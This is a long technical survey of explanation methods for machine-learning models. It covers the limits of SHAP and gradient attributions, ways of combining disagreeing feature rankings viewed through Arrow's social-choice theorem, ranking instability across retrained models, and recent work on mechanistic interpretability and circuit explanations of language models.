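| gradient | any smooth function with a limit on its slope, or any polynomial | a function with limits on its slope and on how fast the slope changes |
| SHAP | a decision tree of any depth | a tree of limited depth |
| a rule that most matching cases obey | a tree of any depth | a tree of limited depth |
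| a rule that all matching cases obey | – | a tree of any depth |
| some input with a different decision | a tree of any depth, or any continuous function | a tree of limited depth |
| the nearest input with a different decision | – | a tree of any depth, or any continuous function |

SHAP fails on deep trees because its values depend on too few of the model's outputs, which has little to do with the model being strange. When SHAP replaces absent features independently of the others, an applicant's SHAP values depend only on the average output and the outputs for people who share at least one exact feature value with her. If the features are continuous, a random sample will contain no such people. A tree with enough branches can therefore give everyone in the sample any score, while a few very small leaves elsewhere produce the required SHAP values.

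The failure extends to additive models, which have no interactions, if deep trees describe the effect of each feature. Günther and colleagues call additive models the prime example of a class on which SHAP should succeed, because SHAP recovers exactly what each feature's function contributes at the applicant's value. But the theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues relies on the same formula, and knowing exactly what a function contributes at one value need not reveal anything about what it contributes at the next.

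SHAP can also be uninformative for simple models if their features are closely related. Suppose two features are always equal in the data. SHAP still runs the model on inputs where they differ, and the model's outputs there can be anything without affecting any prediction on real data. Günther and colleagues prove that SHAP is then uninformative even for functions that are constant on each square of a fixed grid and have an average output of zero.

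So the objection is partly right. When the user knows that the model is simple, its attributions can be informative, and she doesn't need to worry about every function that a neural network could represent. But if she has no evidence that the model is simple, she can conclude no more from its attributions than from those of a complex model, even if it is in fact simple. Developers could supply this evidence by building models with a known limit on their complexity.

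The positive results are also weak. A tree of depth 20 can have more than a million leaves, and the proof that SHAP is informative for such trees uses samples at least that large. Günther and colleagues also present informativeness as necessary but not sufficient for a useful explanation.

If one explanation is uninformative for a rich class in the table, any finite number of explanations is too, though the proof for rules requires that the rules not overlap. This result covers only what a user can rule out with certainty. Günther and colleagues leave open whether many explanations could make some models improbable. Overseers in most fields rely on probabilistic evidence, so many explanations together may be more useful than the theorem implies.

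By the same standard, direct queries have no general advantage. An input with a different decision is a single query and its answer, and for a rich model class it gives no information about any other input. The advantage of a query is that the user chooses the input. If she asks about a raise to 55, she gets the answer she wanted, and she needs to assume something about the model only if she also wants to know about 54 or 56. If the model's output cannot change faster than a known rate, a query also gives information about nearby inputs, provided the user sees the score as well as the decision. This agrees with Bilodeau and colleagues' findings.

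All this theory concerns tabular data, and Günther and colleagues leave text and language models to later work. They think such explanations can still help someone who is debugging code or exploring data, who can treat an attribution as a hint and check it. They are concerned about decisions on loans, jobs or university places, where people expect to rely on what an explanation appears to show.

*We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) proposes that developers report how stable SHAP values are around each case, to make SHAP more reliable without replacing it. One example compares the SHAP value for a patient's age with the values for age among the patient's 50 nearest neighbours. With a guarantee of local stability, SHAP values become informative in the sense that Günther and colleagues defined. This guarantee is not always available, because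 SHAP values add up to the output, apart from a constant, and so cannot be stable where the output jumps. Even where the values are stable, some common ways of reading them require a model without interactions.

The other proposal concerns the common practice of averaging the size of each feature's SHAP values over the data and discarding the features with small averages. Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg (2025), in *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values*, show that a feature can affect the model's outputs even when its SHAP value is zero for every case in the data. This can happen because the SHAP calculation also uses the model's outputs for combinations of features that never occur, and these can cancel out the feature's effect on real cases. Discarding becomes safe if the average also covers those artificial combinations. For an overseer who wants to know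 whether a model uses ethnicity, this is one of the few guarantees that a small average means the feature is unimportant.

### Building attributions from simple functions

Taimeskhanov and Garreau gave up completeness and kept linearity, starting from models whose output is nonzero only inside a single box of inputs. For example, a model might take income and debt ratio, each scaled from 0 to 1, and output 1 if income is between 0.4 and 0.6 and debt ratio is between 0.1 and 0.9, and 0 otherwise. For an applicant who meets both conditions, one of their proposals gives each feature the width of the other's interval, so income gets 0.8 and debt ratio gets 0.2. Income gets more credit because its condition is harder to meet, whereas most people would meet the debt condition.

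To extend from boxes to continuous models, the proof assumes that attributions are linear and that as models' outputs become more alike, their attributions do too. Under these two conditions, every attribution is a weighted total of the model's outputs at various inputs, with weights that do not depend on the model. This total is easy to write down for the many common neural networks that are linear within each of a finite number of regions. If the weights are positive, each region contributes the network's output at a central point times the region's total weight. Gradients don't have this form, because a wiggle of 0.02 points in a model's output can reverse them.

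Giving up completeness does not by itself make these attributions informative. The choice just described leads to the partial dependence plot, which averages the output over all the other features. Income is the only feature in the six models above, so its attribution is the score at 50, which is 50 in all six models whether the score is rising or falling.

Taimeskhanov and Garreau leave the choice of weights to the user and prove no guarantee for recourse or spurious features. They begin to work out the best weights for linear models, judged by how many of the features the model uses are picked out by the attributions. This requires models for which the right answer is already known. They think finding weights that are optimal for all models is generally not feasible.

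But their framework allows negative weights, so it permits a method that would help the applicant. This method gives the output at an income of 55 a weight of 1 and the output at her present income a weight of −1. The attribution is the change in her score if she earned five thousand more, which is +5 for the three rising models and −5 for the three falling ones. The method is linear, and the bank can compute it by running the model twice.

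## 2022 to 2026: combining feature rankings from several methods or several models

Many data scientists run several attribution methods on the same prediction. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and finance companies for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*. Twenty-two said they almost always used more than one method, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree.

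Combining feature rankings from several methods into one ranking resembles Arrow's problem, with methods as voters and features as options. A similar problem arises when a bank trains its model several times and the same method ranks the features differently each time.

### How much the methods disagree

The people Krishna and colleagues interviewed saw a disagreement when two methods picked different top features, gave a top feature opposite signs, or ordered the top features differently. They seldom compared the numerical scores directly. One interviewee had seen a case where a bankruptcy counted towards a loan refusal in one explanation and against it in another.

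Krishna and colleagues then compared six methods on tables, text and photographs. The methods were SHAP, four that use gradients, and LIME, which fits a simple linear model to the outputs around an input. On a neural network that predicted a defendant's risk of reoffending from seven features, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods gave negatively correlated rankings for several defendants. For news articles, most pairs put fewer than a tenth of the top words in the same position. For photographs, agreement depended on the size of the features. LIME and SHAP scored whole regions of a picture, and their rankings had a correlation of 0.90. Integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, which averages the gradients of noisy copies of the picture, scored single pixels, and their rankings had a correlation of 0.001.

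Some of the disagreement arises simply because the methods measure different things. On the defendants' data, plain gradients agreed closely with SmoothGrad, and integrated gradients agreed closely with a method that multiplies each gradient by the feature's value, but methods from different pairs disagreed strongly. Plain gradients and SmoothGrad measure how steeply the output responds to a feature, whereas the other two also take into account how large the feature's value is. Sarpong and Commey argue that it usually makes no sense to ask which of two conflicting explanations is correct. *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution* (2024) points out that even a single method can give conflicting explanations if the user changes the baseline.

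Practitioners have no agreed way to settle these conflicts. Krishna and colleagues showed pairs of explanations to 25 researchers and engineers and asked which they would rely on. In 86% of the responses, people either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or did not know what to do.

### Proposals for a combined ranking

Bhatt, Weller and Moura (2020), in *Evaluating and Aggregating Feature-based Model Explanations*, had already suggested combining methods by taking the mean or median of their scores. For rankings, they mentioned the Kemeny–Young rule, which picks the ranking that contradicts the fewest of the methods' pairwise comparisons, and they noted that the task belongs to social choice theory.

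Bhatt and colleagues proved that the error of the mean explanation is at most the average of the methods' errors, but the best method may still have a smaller error than the mean. The result also assumes that every method tries to estimate the same optimal explanation, which can exist only after the user has settled on a question. If one method estimates the effect of a small raise in an applicant's income and another compares the applicant with the average applicant, their mean estimates neither quantity.

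Averaging can also understate a feature's importance when its scores have different signs. *When Can You Trust Your Explanations?* (2024) notes that scores of v, v and −2v average to zero, although every method scores the feature as relevant. Suppose three methods give income scores of +10, +10 and −20, and all give age a score of +5. Every method ranks income above age by absolute value, but the mean is 0 for income and 5 for age. Ranking features by the mean therefore violates weak Pareto. The paper avoids the cancellation by ranking features by absolute value before combining the rankings.

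Chatterjee, Colombo and Raimundo (2025) made the most elaborate of these proposals in *Multi-criteria Rank-based Aggregation for Explainable AI*. They ran LIME, SHAP and Anchors, and converted the rules that Anchors produces into rankings. They scored each explanation for simplicity, faithfulness to the model and stability, and turned these scores into voting weights. In tests on five datasets, a weighted sum did better than weighted versions of Borda's and Condorcet's rules. Their main aim was to produce a combined explanation that was not the worst on any of the three measures.

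In this weighted sum, a feature gets one point for first place, a quarter for second, a ninth for third and so on. It is a points rule like Borda's, but it rewards first place much more. An invented example with equal weights shows how it violates independence.

| | First applicant | Second applicant |
|---|---|---|
| Method 1 | income, debt, age | age, income, debt |
| Method 2 | income, debt, age | age, income, debt |
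| Method 3 | debt, income, age | debt, income, age |
| Points for income | 2.25 | 0.75 |
| Points for debt | 1.50 | 1.22 |

Each method ranks income and debt in the same order for both applicants, but the combined ranking reverses them because age has changed position. Borda's rule keeps income ahead of debt both times, by 8 points to 7 and by 6 to 5. No method places age between income and debt, so the weighted sum violates even Maskin's weaker condition, which he designed to stop a losing candidate from spoiling an election. This matters in practice because 16 of the 25 people Krishna and colleagues interviewed said they checked the relative order of particular features, such as salary and credit score.

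### Are methods like voters?

Applying Arrow's conditions one by one to explanation methods is an inference that none of these researchers proved. *ArrowFlow* (2026) makes a similar argument about a machine-learning system that combines rankings of its inputs. The system's rule satisfies weak Pareto on an unrestricted domain and has no dictator, so it must violate independence.

Rankings from two methods can vary independently even when they come from the same model and input. In a model without interactions between features, a developer can choose each feature's slope at the input separately from its total effect between the baseline and the input. Any ranking by gradients can therefore occur together with any ranking by integrated gradients, which satisfies Arrow's condition of an unrestricted domain. With three or more features, his theorem applies to every rule that must combine these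 two rankings for all such models.

A bank with one linear model has a much smaller domain. The gradients are the same for every applicant, so their ranking of the features never changes, just as the ranking of theories by simplicity never changes. Adding SHAP to gradients and integrated gradients may not help either. In a model without interactions, SHAP and integrated gradients give identical attributions if they use the same baseline, so a majority vote would always match their ranking, whatever the ranking from plain gradients.

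Weak Pareto is a reasonable condition for a summary, though methods that all agree can all be wrong. The social ordering condition is useful if someone needs a single list. Non-dictatorship is much harder to defend here than in politics, because explanation methods, unlike voters, have no claim to be heard. If only one method measures what the overseer wants to know, she should follow it every time. Arrow's theorem still holds in that case, but it isn't an obstacle, because non-dictatorship has no value to her.

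### Whether the scores have a common unit

Most attribution methods produce scores as well as rankings but, as with Sen's utilities, the scores help only if they are comparable. In the interviews by Krishna and colleagues, 24 of the 25 data scientists said that scores from different methods are not directly comparable, because LIME reports the weights of a linear model while SHAP divides up the model's output.

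The bank's model scores an applicant at twice her income in thousands of euros minus her debt ratio, so its gradients are 2 for income and −1 for debt. If the bank records income in euros instead, the gradient for income falls to 0.002 and debt ranks first. The SHAP values stay at +20 and −10 because they are measured in points of score. In Sen's example, each person could at least compare the options on her own scale, but with gradients, even the order of the features within one method depends on the units unless someone first rescales the features.

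Recent measurements also suggest that LIME and SHAP respond to different things. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) tested how explanations changed when age was grouped into bands. The change in the model's prediction correlated at 0.42 to 0.76 with the change in age's SHAP value, but at about 0.10 with the change in its LIME value. One possible reason is that the constant term in LIME's linear model can absorb a change in the level of the output. Another is noise, since LIME's results for the same case varied 2.5 to 4.6 times as much as SHAP's. The experiment could not separate these two causes.

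SHAP and integrated gradients have a common unit when they use the same baseline, because both divide the same difference in the model's output among the features. A user can therefore meaningfully average their scores instead of combining rankings, which avoids Arrow's difficulty. But the average of two complete and linear methods is also complete and linear, so the theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues still applies. The user may be unable to tell from the average whether a higher income would raise the model's output.

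*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) instead changes the models, by making agreement between explanation methods one of the goals of training. This resembles Black's restriction on preferences. An overseer then has less reason to worry about which method to choose. But agreement is weak evidence that the methods are right, because two methods that always agree can both miss the same thing.

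### One method and several models

Now suppose the bank uses only SHAP but retrains its model on the same data with different random choices. If income and debt ratio are closely related, one model may rely mostly on income and another, equally accurate model mostly on debt ratio. Researchers call the set of models that fit the same data about equally well the Rashomon set, after a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same events.

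Caraker and colleagues proved that such models limit what any ranking of features can do. They rank features by their overall importance in a model, such as the average size of their SHAP values across all applicants. They consider three properties:

- Faithfulness: the ranking never places one feature above another if the model gives the other more importance.
- Stability: the ranking is the same for every model in the set.
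- Totality: the ranking places one feature above the other in every pair, with no ties.

If two models in the set order some pair of features in opposite ways, no ranking can be faithful, stable and total. Say the first model gives more importance to income and the second to debt. A total ranking must put one of these features above the other, and stability requires the same order for both models, so the ranking is unfaithful to one of them.

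Caraker and colleagues had a computer check the proof, but their written definition of faithfulness is too strong because it requires the ranking to reproduce every difference in importance. Under that definition, faithfulness and stability contradict each other even without totality, because the ranking would have to put income above debt and debt above income. Their remedy, allowing ties, helps only with the weaker definition in the list.

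The theorem assumes that models with opposite orders exist. Caraker and colleagues show that such models can arise when two features are interchangeable in the data. If a model relies more on the first feature, swapping its two inputs gives an equally accurate model that relies more on the second.

This argument does not use correlation. Correlation matters because training can more easily shift importance between two features when they are correlated. In a linear regression, the variance of the difference between two estimated weights is proportional to 1/(1 − ρ), where ρ is the correlation between the features, so it is 50 times as large at a correlation of 0.98 as at zero. But correlation alone does not make a ranking unstable. In data from the lender Lending Club, Caraker and colleagues found no unstable pairs, although an applicant's age and length of credit history had a correlation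 of 0.86, because age was about three times as important. Their main claim that no ranking can have all three properties when features are correlated is therefore too broad.

They also prove a bound on how often a stable ranking can be right. If two features are interchangeable and ties in importance never occur, half of all training runs give more importance to the first feature and half to the second. A stable and total ranking has to choose one order, so it is wrong for half of the models. The ranking can do better when the features are not quite interchangeable. For example, if 70% of the models give more importance to income, ranking income first is wrong for only 30%.

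### Why this is not a version of Arrow's theorem

Caraker and colleagues looked for a general theorem covering both Arrow's result and their own, but concluded that the two are only analogous. Arrow's conditions conflict even though the social ranking can depend on everyone's ballot, whereas Caraker and colleagues require one constant ranking that agrees with every model. In Arrow's terms, this would make every voter a dictator, which is impossible as soon as two voters disagree. Their proof needs no independence condition and no third option. They say a theorem general enough to cover both results would be a one-line observation. They suggest that Sen's Paretian liberal may be a closer parallel, with each model having a "right" to settle the ranking, but do not pursue the idea.

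The practical value of their work therefore depends less on the difficulty of the theorem than on how often equally good models disagree.

### How common the instability is

In a breast cancer dataset, two measurements of cell nuclei, "worst perimeter" and "worst area", have a correlation of 0.98. Caraker and colleagues trained 50 models with XGBoost, a program that builds models from decision trees, and the less common ranking order of these two features appeared in 48% of them. Among all 435 pairs of features, 37% were unstable, meaning that the less common order appeared in more than 10% of the models. Part of this instability came from using different test data for each model, and 23% of the pairs were unstable when the test data stayed the same.

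They found more instability in neural networks, where 87% of the pairs were unstable across 20 models. SHAP is partly random for such networks because it works from a sample, so they also explained one fixed network 20 times. Only 11% of the pairs were unstable in that test, so most of the instability came from differences between the models.

The broadest evidence comes from Caraker and colleagues, who surveyed 77 public datasets. They trained 20 XGBoost models on each dataset and looked at pairs of features with a correlation above 0.5. They counted a dataset as unstable if any of these pairs was unstable, and 52 (68%) were. The rate was 35% for datasets with fewer than 20 features and 93% for the rest.

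With only 20 models, the survey can easily miss instability. It counts a pair as unstable if at least three models disagree with the others. If the true rate of disagreement is 10%, the survey labels the pair unstable only 32% of the time. The paper elsewhere gives the survey's power as about 60%, which is correct for a true rate of 15%.

The survey by Caraker and colleagues is good evidence that instability is common, but 68% is not a reliable minimum, although they conclude that it is a conservative lower bound. Chance can also make a dataset look unstable. A pair of features with a true disagreement rate of 5%, well below their threshold, still has a 7.5% chance of being counted. If a dataset had 30 such pairs that varied independently, the chance of counting at least one would be about 90%. This may be one reason why nearly all the datasets with many features were unstable. The survey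 also counts pairs of features that hardly matter to the model.

Caraker and colleagues simulated 10,000 loan applications with five related kinds of income, such as salary and bonus, and trained 25 models. Of the 6,602 applicants who were refused, 43% would get a different main reason for refusal depending on which model the lender used.

### Averages and ties

Their remedy, DASH, is to train many models, average each feature's importance across them, and report a tie when the averages are too close. Averaging here avoids the problem of comparing scores from different methods, because all the models predict the same thing on the same scale and SHAP measures importance in the same unit for each. How two features compare depends only on their own scores, as with the median grades that satisfy a version of Arrow's conditions.

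In simulated data with related features, averaging 25 models reduced how often pairs of features changed order from 16–19% to 3–4%. But the two measurements of cell nuclei still changed order 30% of the time with 25 models. Caraker and colleagues report a rate of zero with 50 models, but they had only 50 models to draw from, so every group of 50 was the same unless they drew some models more than once. Their formula implies that about 120 models are needed to reduce the rate for this pair to 5%.

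Reporting ties resembles economists' attempts to relax the requirements on the social ordering. A stable ranking that contradicts no model can put income above age only if no model does the opposite. This is essentially Sen's rule from 1969, with models in place of people, so a single unusual model can force a tie. DASH avoids this veto by using an average, which will contradict some models.

The two remedies also share a difficulty with transitivity. Two averages are almost never equal, so DASH needs a statistical test to decide which differences are too small to report. Suppose three features have average importances of 10, 9 and 8, and the test treats any gap below 1.5 as a tie. The first feature ties with the second and the second with the third, but the first ranks above the third. A numbered list cannot represent such ties. Economists who rank from uncertain estimates also use ties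 when differences are too small to report. *A Discrimination Report Card* (2023) relates its grades to Condorcet's method, but treats a close contest between two candidates as a draw.

Ties are easier to accept in feature rankings than in politics, because a bank can tell an applicant that income and debt were both important, while a committee that ranks two policies equally still has to choose one. Caraker and colleagues recommend giving joint reasons like the bank's. This leaves out only the order of the two features, which another training run could easily have reversed.

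The bank could also avoid the contradiction by ranking the features separately for each model and accepting that the ranking may change after retraining. Or it could list tied features alphabetically. That ranking is stable and total, but if the features are interchangeable, it is wrong for about half the models. Caraker and colleagues claim that only two families of methods exist: rankings of single models and averages with ties. The alphabetical list belongs to neither family, though few people would want to use it.

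### Whether an average describes the model in use

A bank usually makes its decisions with one model. Suppose it records both the income that applicants declare and the income on their payslips, which nearly always match. Its model gives all the weight to declared income, while an equally accurate model would give all of it to payslip income. When SHAP values are averaged over many training runs, the two features tie. But if a clerk mistypes an applicant's declared income, the error affects her score in full, while correcting her payslip record would not change it. This difference shows up in the SHAP values of the bank's own model but is lost in the average.

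Averaging can also mislead an overseer looking for a forbidden feature. If the model in use relies on ethnicity and the other 24 do not, averaging divides the importance of ethnicity by 25. If only the other 24 rely on it, the average indicates a fault that the model in use does not have.

Caraker and colleagues go too far when they describe an audit of a single model as a coin flip. In their example, two auditors examine models from different training runs and reach opposite conclusions about whether their model relies on a stand-in for race, such as a postcode. Both auditors may be right, because the models may rely on the postcode to different degrees. Each audit's result is unreliable only as a claim about the training procedure or about future models.

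Elsewhere they distinguish what a particular model learned from what models of its kind tend to learn, and DASH addresses only the second. For debugging a model in use, they recommend reporting its own SHAP values with a warning about instability. Stability matters more to a medical researcher who wants to know which measurements predict cancer, since a finding that disappears after retraining is weak evidence about the disease. It also matters to a bank that retrains its model every month and wants to publish one list of reasons.

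The bank could remove the mismatch by making its decisions with the average score of all 25 models. SHAP values are linear in the model, so the averages of an applicant's SHAP values across the 25 models would then be the exact SHAP values of the model in use. The bank would have to average each applicant's signed SHAP values, instead of the overall sizes that DASH averages, and run all 25 models for every application.

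## 2024 to 2026: explaining language models, and building models that can be explained

Even an exact set of SHAP values describes only how a model's inputs affect its output. A language model, the kind of system behind a chatbot, takes the words of a conversation as input and predicts its reply one word or piece of a word at a time. Scores for the words in a request can show which part influenced the reply, but not whether the model calculated an answer or had memorised it, or whether it would have replied differently if the request had looked less like a test.

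Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out the steps a network takes between input and output, and to describe them in terms people understand. The result may be a short program, or a circuit, which is a small part of the network that seems to produce a particular behaviour.

### Axioms for a step-by-step explanation

Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues (2025) found in *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations* that researchers judged mechanistic explanations by improvised standards, and proposed axioms instead. They divide the model into steps and require the explanation to be a program with the same number of steps. Because the model works with long lists of numbers and the program works with ideas such as "this clause is true", the explanation must also translate between the two. At each step i, αᵢ turns the model's numbers into the program's terms, and γᵢ turns the program's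 terms back into numbers.

Let t(x) be the model's output for input x, Tᵢ(x) its numbers after i steps, and Rᵢ the steps that remain. Let hᵢ be step i of the program and Hᵢ its first i steps together. For some small error rate ε, each of these equations must hold at every step with a probability of at least 1 − ε:

- Prefix equivalence: αᵢ(Tᵢ(x)) = Hᵢ(α₀(x)). After i steps, the program's state matches the model's.
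- Component equivalence: αᵢ(Tᵢ(x)) = hᵢ(αᵢ₋₁(Tᵢ₋₁(x))). If the program begins step i from the model's state, it also ends the step in the model's state.
- Prefix replaceability: t(x) = Rᵢ(γᵢ(Hᵢ(α₀(x)))). If the program does the first i steps and the model does the rest, the output stays the same.
- Component replaceability: t(x) = Rᵢ(γᵢ(hᵢ(αᵢ₋₁(Tᵢ₋₁(x))))). If the program does only step i, the output stays the same.

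The two prefix axioms exist because errors accumulate. If each of fifty steps is wrong for a different 2% of inputs, every step looks accurate by itself, but the whole program could be wrong for every input.

Palumbo and colleagues tested the axioms on a small transformer, the type of network used in most language models. They had trained it to solve 2-SAT problems. A 2-SAT problem gives a list of clauses with two conditions each, such as "a or b" and "b or not c", and asks whether the variables can be set to true or false so that every clause is satisfied. Their problems had ten clauses and up to five variables, so there were at most 32 combinations to try. The model answered 99.76% of new problems correctly.

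The model's first half reads the clauses and stores each one at the position of its second variable. In the second half, 34 neurons respond to problems that are satisfied by particular assignments of true or false to the variables, and strong activity in any one of these neurons makes the model answer "satisfiable". The model tries every assignment, although much faster methods exist for large problems.

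Palumbo and colleagues described the 34 neurons in two ways. The first uses simple rules, under which a neuron is active if any choice on a list satisfies the problem. The second uses decision trees, because some choices turned out to make a neuron less active. The table gives upper limits on the error rates, with 95% confidence.

| Part of the explanation | Wrong about the model's state | Changes the model's answer |
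|---|---|---|
| reading the clauses | 0.004% | 4.2% |
| 34 neurons, simple rules | 30.9% | 0.3% |
| 34 neurons, decision trees | 18.2% | 1.3% |
| final step alone | 0.4% | 0.4% |

Neither description of the neurons is better on every axiom, because the decision trees are more accurate about the neurons but the simple rules are more accurate about the answer. A mistake about one neuron often doesn't change the answer, because another active neuron still produces it. Someone who compared only the answers would have chosen the simple rules and missed that they misdescribe at least one neuron in almost a third of problems.

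The four axioms do not contradict one another, because a copy of the model satisfies all of them without error if the program may use the model's own operations. A copy explains nothing, but Palumbo and colleagues leave readability out of the axioms because they consider it subjective. They do not prove that a readable program with a low error rate exists for models in general. Their evidence is the 2-SAT model and a model that adds numbers modulo 113, which other researchers had already explained.

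For the addition model, the result depended on how Palumbo and colleagues decided whether two internal states were equal. The explanation fitted every test when they treated states with the same later effects as equal. When they instead rounded the numbers to one decimal place and compared them directly, the explanation of the middle step was never right.

It also depends on the translations. In the 2-SAT model, γ had to set active neurons well above the threshold for counting them as active. Otherwise, replacing the neurons with the decision trees changed up to 25% of the answers.

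If the translations can be arbitrarily complicated, even an empty explanation satisfies the axioms. α₀ can compute the model's answer from the input, and every later α can compute it from the model's numbers at that point, so the program only has to pass the answer along unchanged. If each γ turns an answer into numbers that make the model give that answer, all four equations hold for every input. Palumbo and colleagues discuss a milder case, where two rival explanations are indistinguishable, and note that allowing only linear translations would distinguish them. An overseer who relies on the axioms must therefore limit the translations, just as a user of SHAP values needs to know some limit on the model.

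The tests can also miss rare behaviour. The explanation of how the model reads clauses made no mistakes on 80,000 test problems, but behaviour that occurs on one input in 100,000 has a 45% chance of never appearing in a test of that size. Backup mechanisms can hide mistakes too, because if two parts of a network do the same job, replacing one with a faulty description may leave the output unchanged. Palumbo and colleagues sketch a stronger axiom that requires replacing several parts at once, but say that nobody can check it efficiently in its present form.

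They propose two more axioms but don't test them. One requires that the program can be turned back into a network with the same design as the original, and the stricter one requires that it can be turned back into the original itself.

### Why a complete explanation has to be long

In *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI*, Suzuki and Wang (2026) ask whether any explanation can cover all of a powerful model's behaviour and still be short enough to read. They call an explanation completely faithful if a fixed program can use it to compute the probability of every possible output to any desired accuracy.

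They measure a model's performance by its surprise at the correct output. If the model gave that output a probability of 1/2, the surprise is 1 bit, and if it gave it 1/1,024, the surprise is 10 bits. They measure the complexity of the environment by the length of the shortest program that turns an input into the correct output. Apart from a constant and a term that grows only with the logarithm of the explanation's length, they proved that:

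average surprise + length of the explanation ≥ average complexity of the correct outputs

The proof treats the explanation as a way to compress the model's output. Anyone who has the explanation can compute the model's probabilities and use a standard code that gives likely outputs short codewords. Each codeword is about as long as the output's surprise, so an output with a probability of 1/1,024 needs about 10 bits. The explanation and the codeword together determine the output, so their combined length cannot be much less than the length of the shortest program that produces it.

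It follows that if a model performs well in a complex environment, no explanation of it can be both short and completely faithful. A model's own files are a completely faithful explanation of it, but even a fairly small language model, with seven billion parameters, takes up 56 billion bits. Reading that much text at a normal speed, day and night, would take about 14 years.

The inequality limits the explanation only when the correct outputs contain information that a good model has to encode. Suppose the correct output is a sequence of a thousand coin tosses. This output is very complex, but a perfect model's surprise is already 1,000 bits, and "every toss is fair" is a short and completely faithful explanation of the model. If the correct output is instead one particular patternless string of a thousand bits, a model that predicts it confidently has almost no surprise, so its explanation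 must contain nearly all of the thousand bits.

The bound is also quite weak for a single question. A program can simply print the answer, so the shortest program for it is never much longer than the answer itself, and the inequality never requires an explanation much longer than that. The bound becomes stronger if a long list of questions counts as one input. A complete explanation of a model that reliably answers a million unrelated factual questions must be long enough to contain the million answers.

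Suzuki and Wang conclude that most uses require both performance and readability, so developers should give up complete faithfulness and explain only the parts of a model's behaviour that matter for the application. They want public institutions to design their rules on the assumption that explanations will always be incomplete. Where somewhat worse performance is acceptable, they suggest that developers might replace the original model with a simpler one that has a completely faithful explanation.

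This is sensible advice, but the theorem provides no method for following it. The theorem covers only perfectly faithful explanations, and Suzuki and Wang leave open how short an explanation could be if a few errors were allowed. It also places no limit on how short the answer to a narrow question can be. For example, whether a loan model ever uses ethnicity is a yes-or-no question, so a one-word answer can be exactly right however large the model is, although it is difficult to find out which answer is correct.

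### One model and thousands of circuits

Circuits are a common way to explain part of a model. To find one, an analyst disables or alters connections in the network and keeps those that matter most for some behaviour. The analyst must choose how to disable a connection, how to measure the effect and how many connections to keep, and each choice has several defensible options.

The European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to document "the general logic of the AI system". *Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026) tested whether two competent analysts who used circuits to write this documentation would file the same statement. The test used GPT-2 small, an early language model, to complete sentences such as "Anna and Tom were in the kitchen, and Tom handed the knife to". The model has 32,491 connections that a circuit might include.

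Mahale varied seven choices and took every option from published software. The plan, fixed in advance, had 18,480 combinations. One method of finding circuits crashed on this task, which left 15,840. Of those, 8,279 produced no circuit because no connection met the threshold for being kept. A fixed program turned each of the remaining 7,561 circuits into a short statement about whether the behaviour came mainly from early, middle or late layers and how widely it was spread.

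Two randomly chosen combinations led to different statements 73.2% of the time. The maximum possible with the nine statements that occurred was about 89%. The most common statement, early layers and widely spread, came from 41.1% of the combinations, while 28.5% pointed to a few components in late layers. Mahale had required in advance that at least 80% of the combinations agree, even by the loosest standard.

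Requiring everyone to measure effects the same way reduced the disagreement most, but only to 59.4%. Much of the remaining disagreement came from differences in circuit size. A third of the circuits had only ten connections, and over a third had at least 5,000.

| Connections in the circuit | Number of circuits | Pairs with different statements | The same for random circuits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2,492 | 45% | 73% |
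| 200 | 199 | 51% | 64% |
| 2,000 | 312 | 57% | 0% |
| 10,000 | 2,067 | 0% | 0% |

The largest circuits would agree even if their connections were chosen at random. A random selection of a thousand or more connections touches every component of the network, so it always leads to the same statement.

Differences in circuit size also explain some of the most striking figures. The median pair of circuits shared only 4% of its connections, but nearly a quarter of all pairs combined a circuit of 10 connections with one of at least 5,000. Even if the smaller circuit lies entirely inside the larger one, such a pair shares at most 0.2% by this measure. The smallest circuits gave correct completions only about half the time, so a careful analyst would probably not have reported them.

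A fairer comparison uses circuits of the same size and leaves size out of the statement. In 27.1% of pairs, the two statements then placed the behaviour in different layers of the network, compared with 38.2% for random circuits. The method does find something real, but its explanations still contradict each other in many cases.

The study covers one small model and one task. Mahale published a plan to repeat it on a second model but had not done so by August 2026. The proposed remedy is for anyone who files such a statement to list the defensible combinations of choices and report what share of them support the statement. Someone would still have to decide which choices are defensible, although a regulator would not have to decide which one is correct.

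### Guarantees for part of a circuit

*Certified Circuits* (Anani, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) removes one source of instability, the analyst's choice of examples to represent a behaviour. The method deletes examples at random, looks for a circuit using the rest, and repeats this many times. It includes a component if nearly every run selects it and excludes it if nearly every run rejects it. Otherwise it makes no decision and leaves the component out.

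Suppose each run deletes each example independently with probability 0.9, and a component needs more than 90% of the runs. If someone adds four examples to the set, a run deletes all four with probability 0.9⁴, or about 66%. Those runs are unaffected, so the component's share can fall by at most 34 percentage points, which leaves it above half. In general, if the deletion probability is p and the required share is τ, the component keeps its majority after r changes as long as pʳ ≥ 1.5 − τ.

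Anani and colleagues slightly overstate the result when they say that the decision itself cannot change. If the runs select a component unless they contain one particular example, the component gets every vote while that example is missing. Adding the example reduces its share to 90%. The method requires more than 90%, so it would then leave the component out.

In tests on image classifiers and GPT-2, the certified circuits had up to 80% fewer components than ordinary ones and were up to 56% more accurate on unfamiliar data. In one circuit for recognising African crocodiles, certification removed neurons that responded to birds and kept those that responded to teeth. This is evidence that some of the unstable components were included only because of the particular examples used to find the circuits.

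But the votes are counted separately for each component, which can be a problem when a network has two ways of doing the same thing. If half the runs select one route and half select the other, neither gets enough votes, and the certified circuit may contain neither route. An overseer therefore can't conclude that a component is unimportant just because the circuit omits it.

The guarantee does not cover the analyst's other choices. In Mahale's study, fixing the sample of prompts reduced the disagreement between statements by only 0.1 percentage points, while fixing the way of measuring effects reduced it by nearly 14. Certified circuits would thus do little to reduce this disagreement, though they might still help someone who needs to know the exact connections.

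### Restricting the models

One response to these problems is to develop better methods. Another is to use models that are easier to explain, much as Black made majority voting work by limiting it to voters with single-peaked preferences.

Additive models, which have no interactions between features, are the simplest example. Bilodeau and colleagues proved that a single attribution can still be uninformative for these models if each feature's function can bend freely. But in a bank's additive model, the attributions for many incomes trace the whole curve for income, apart from a constant. The bank can publish one such curve for each feature, and an applicant can read off how a raise would change the model's output.

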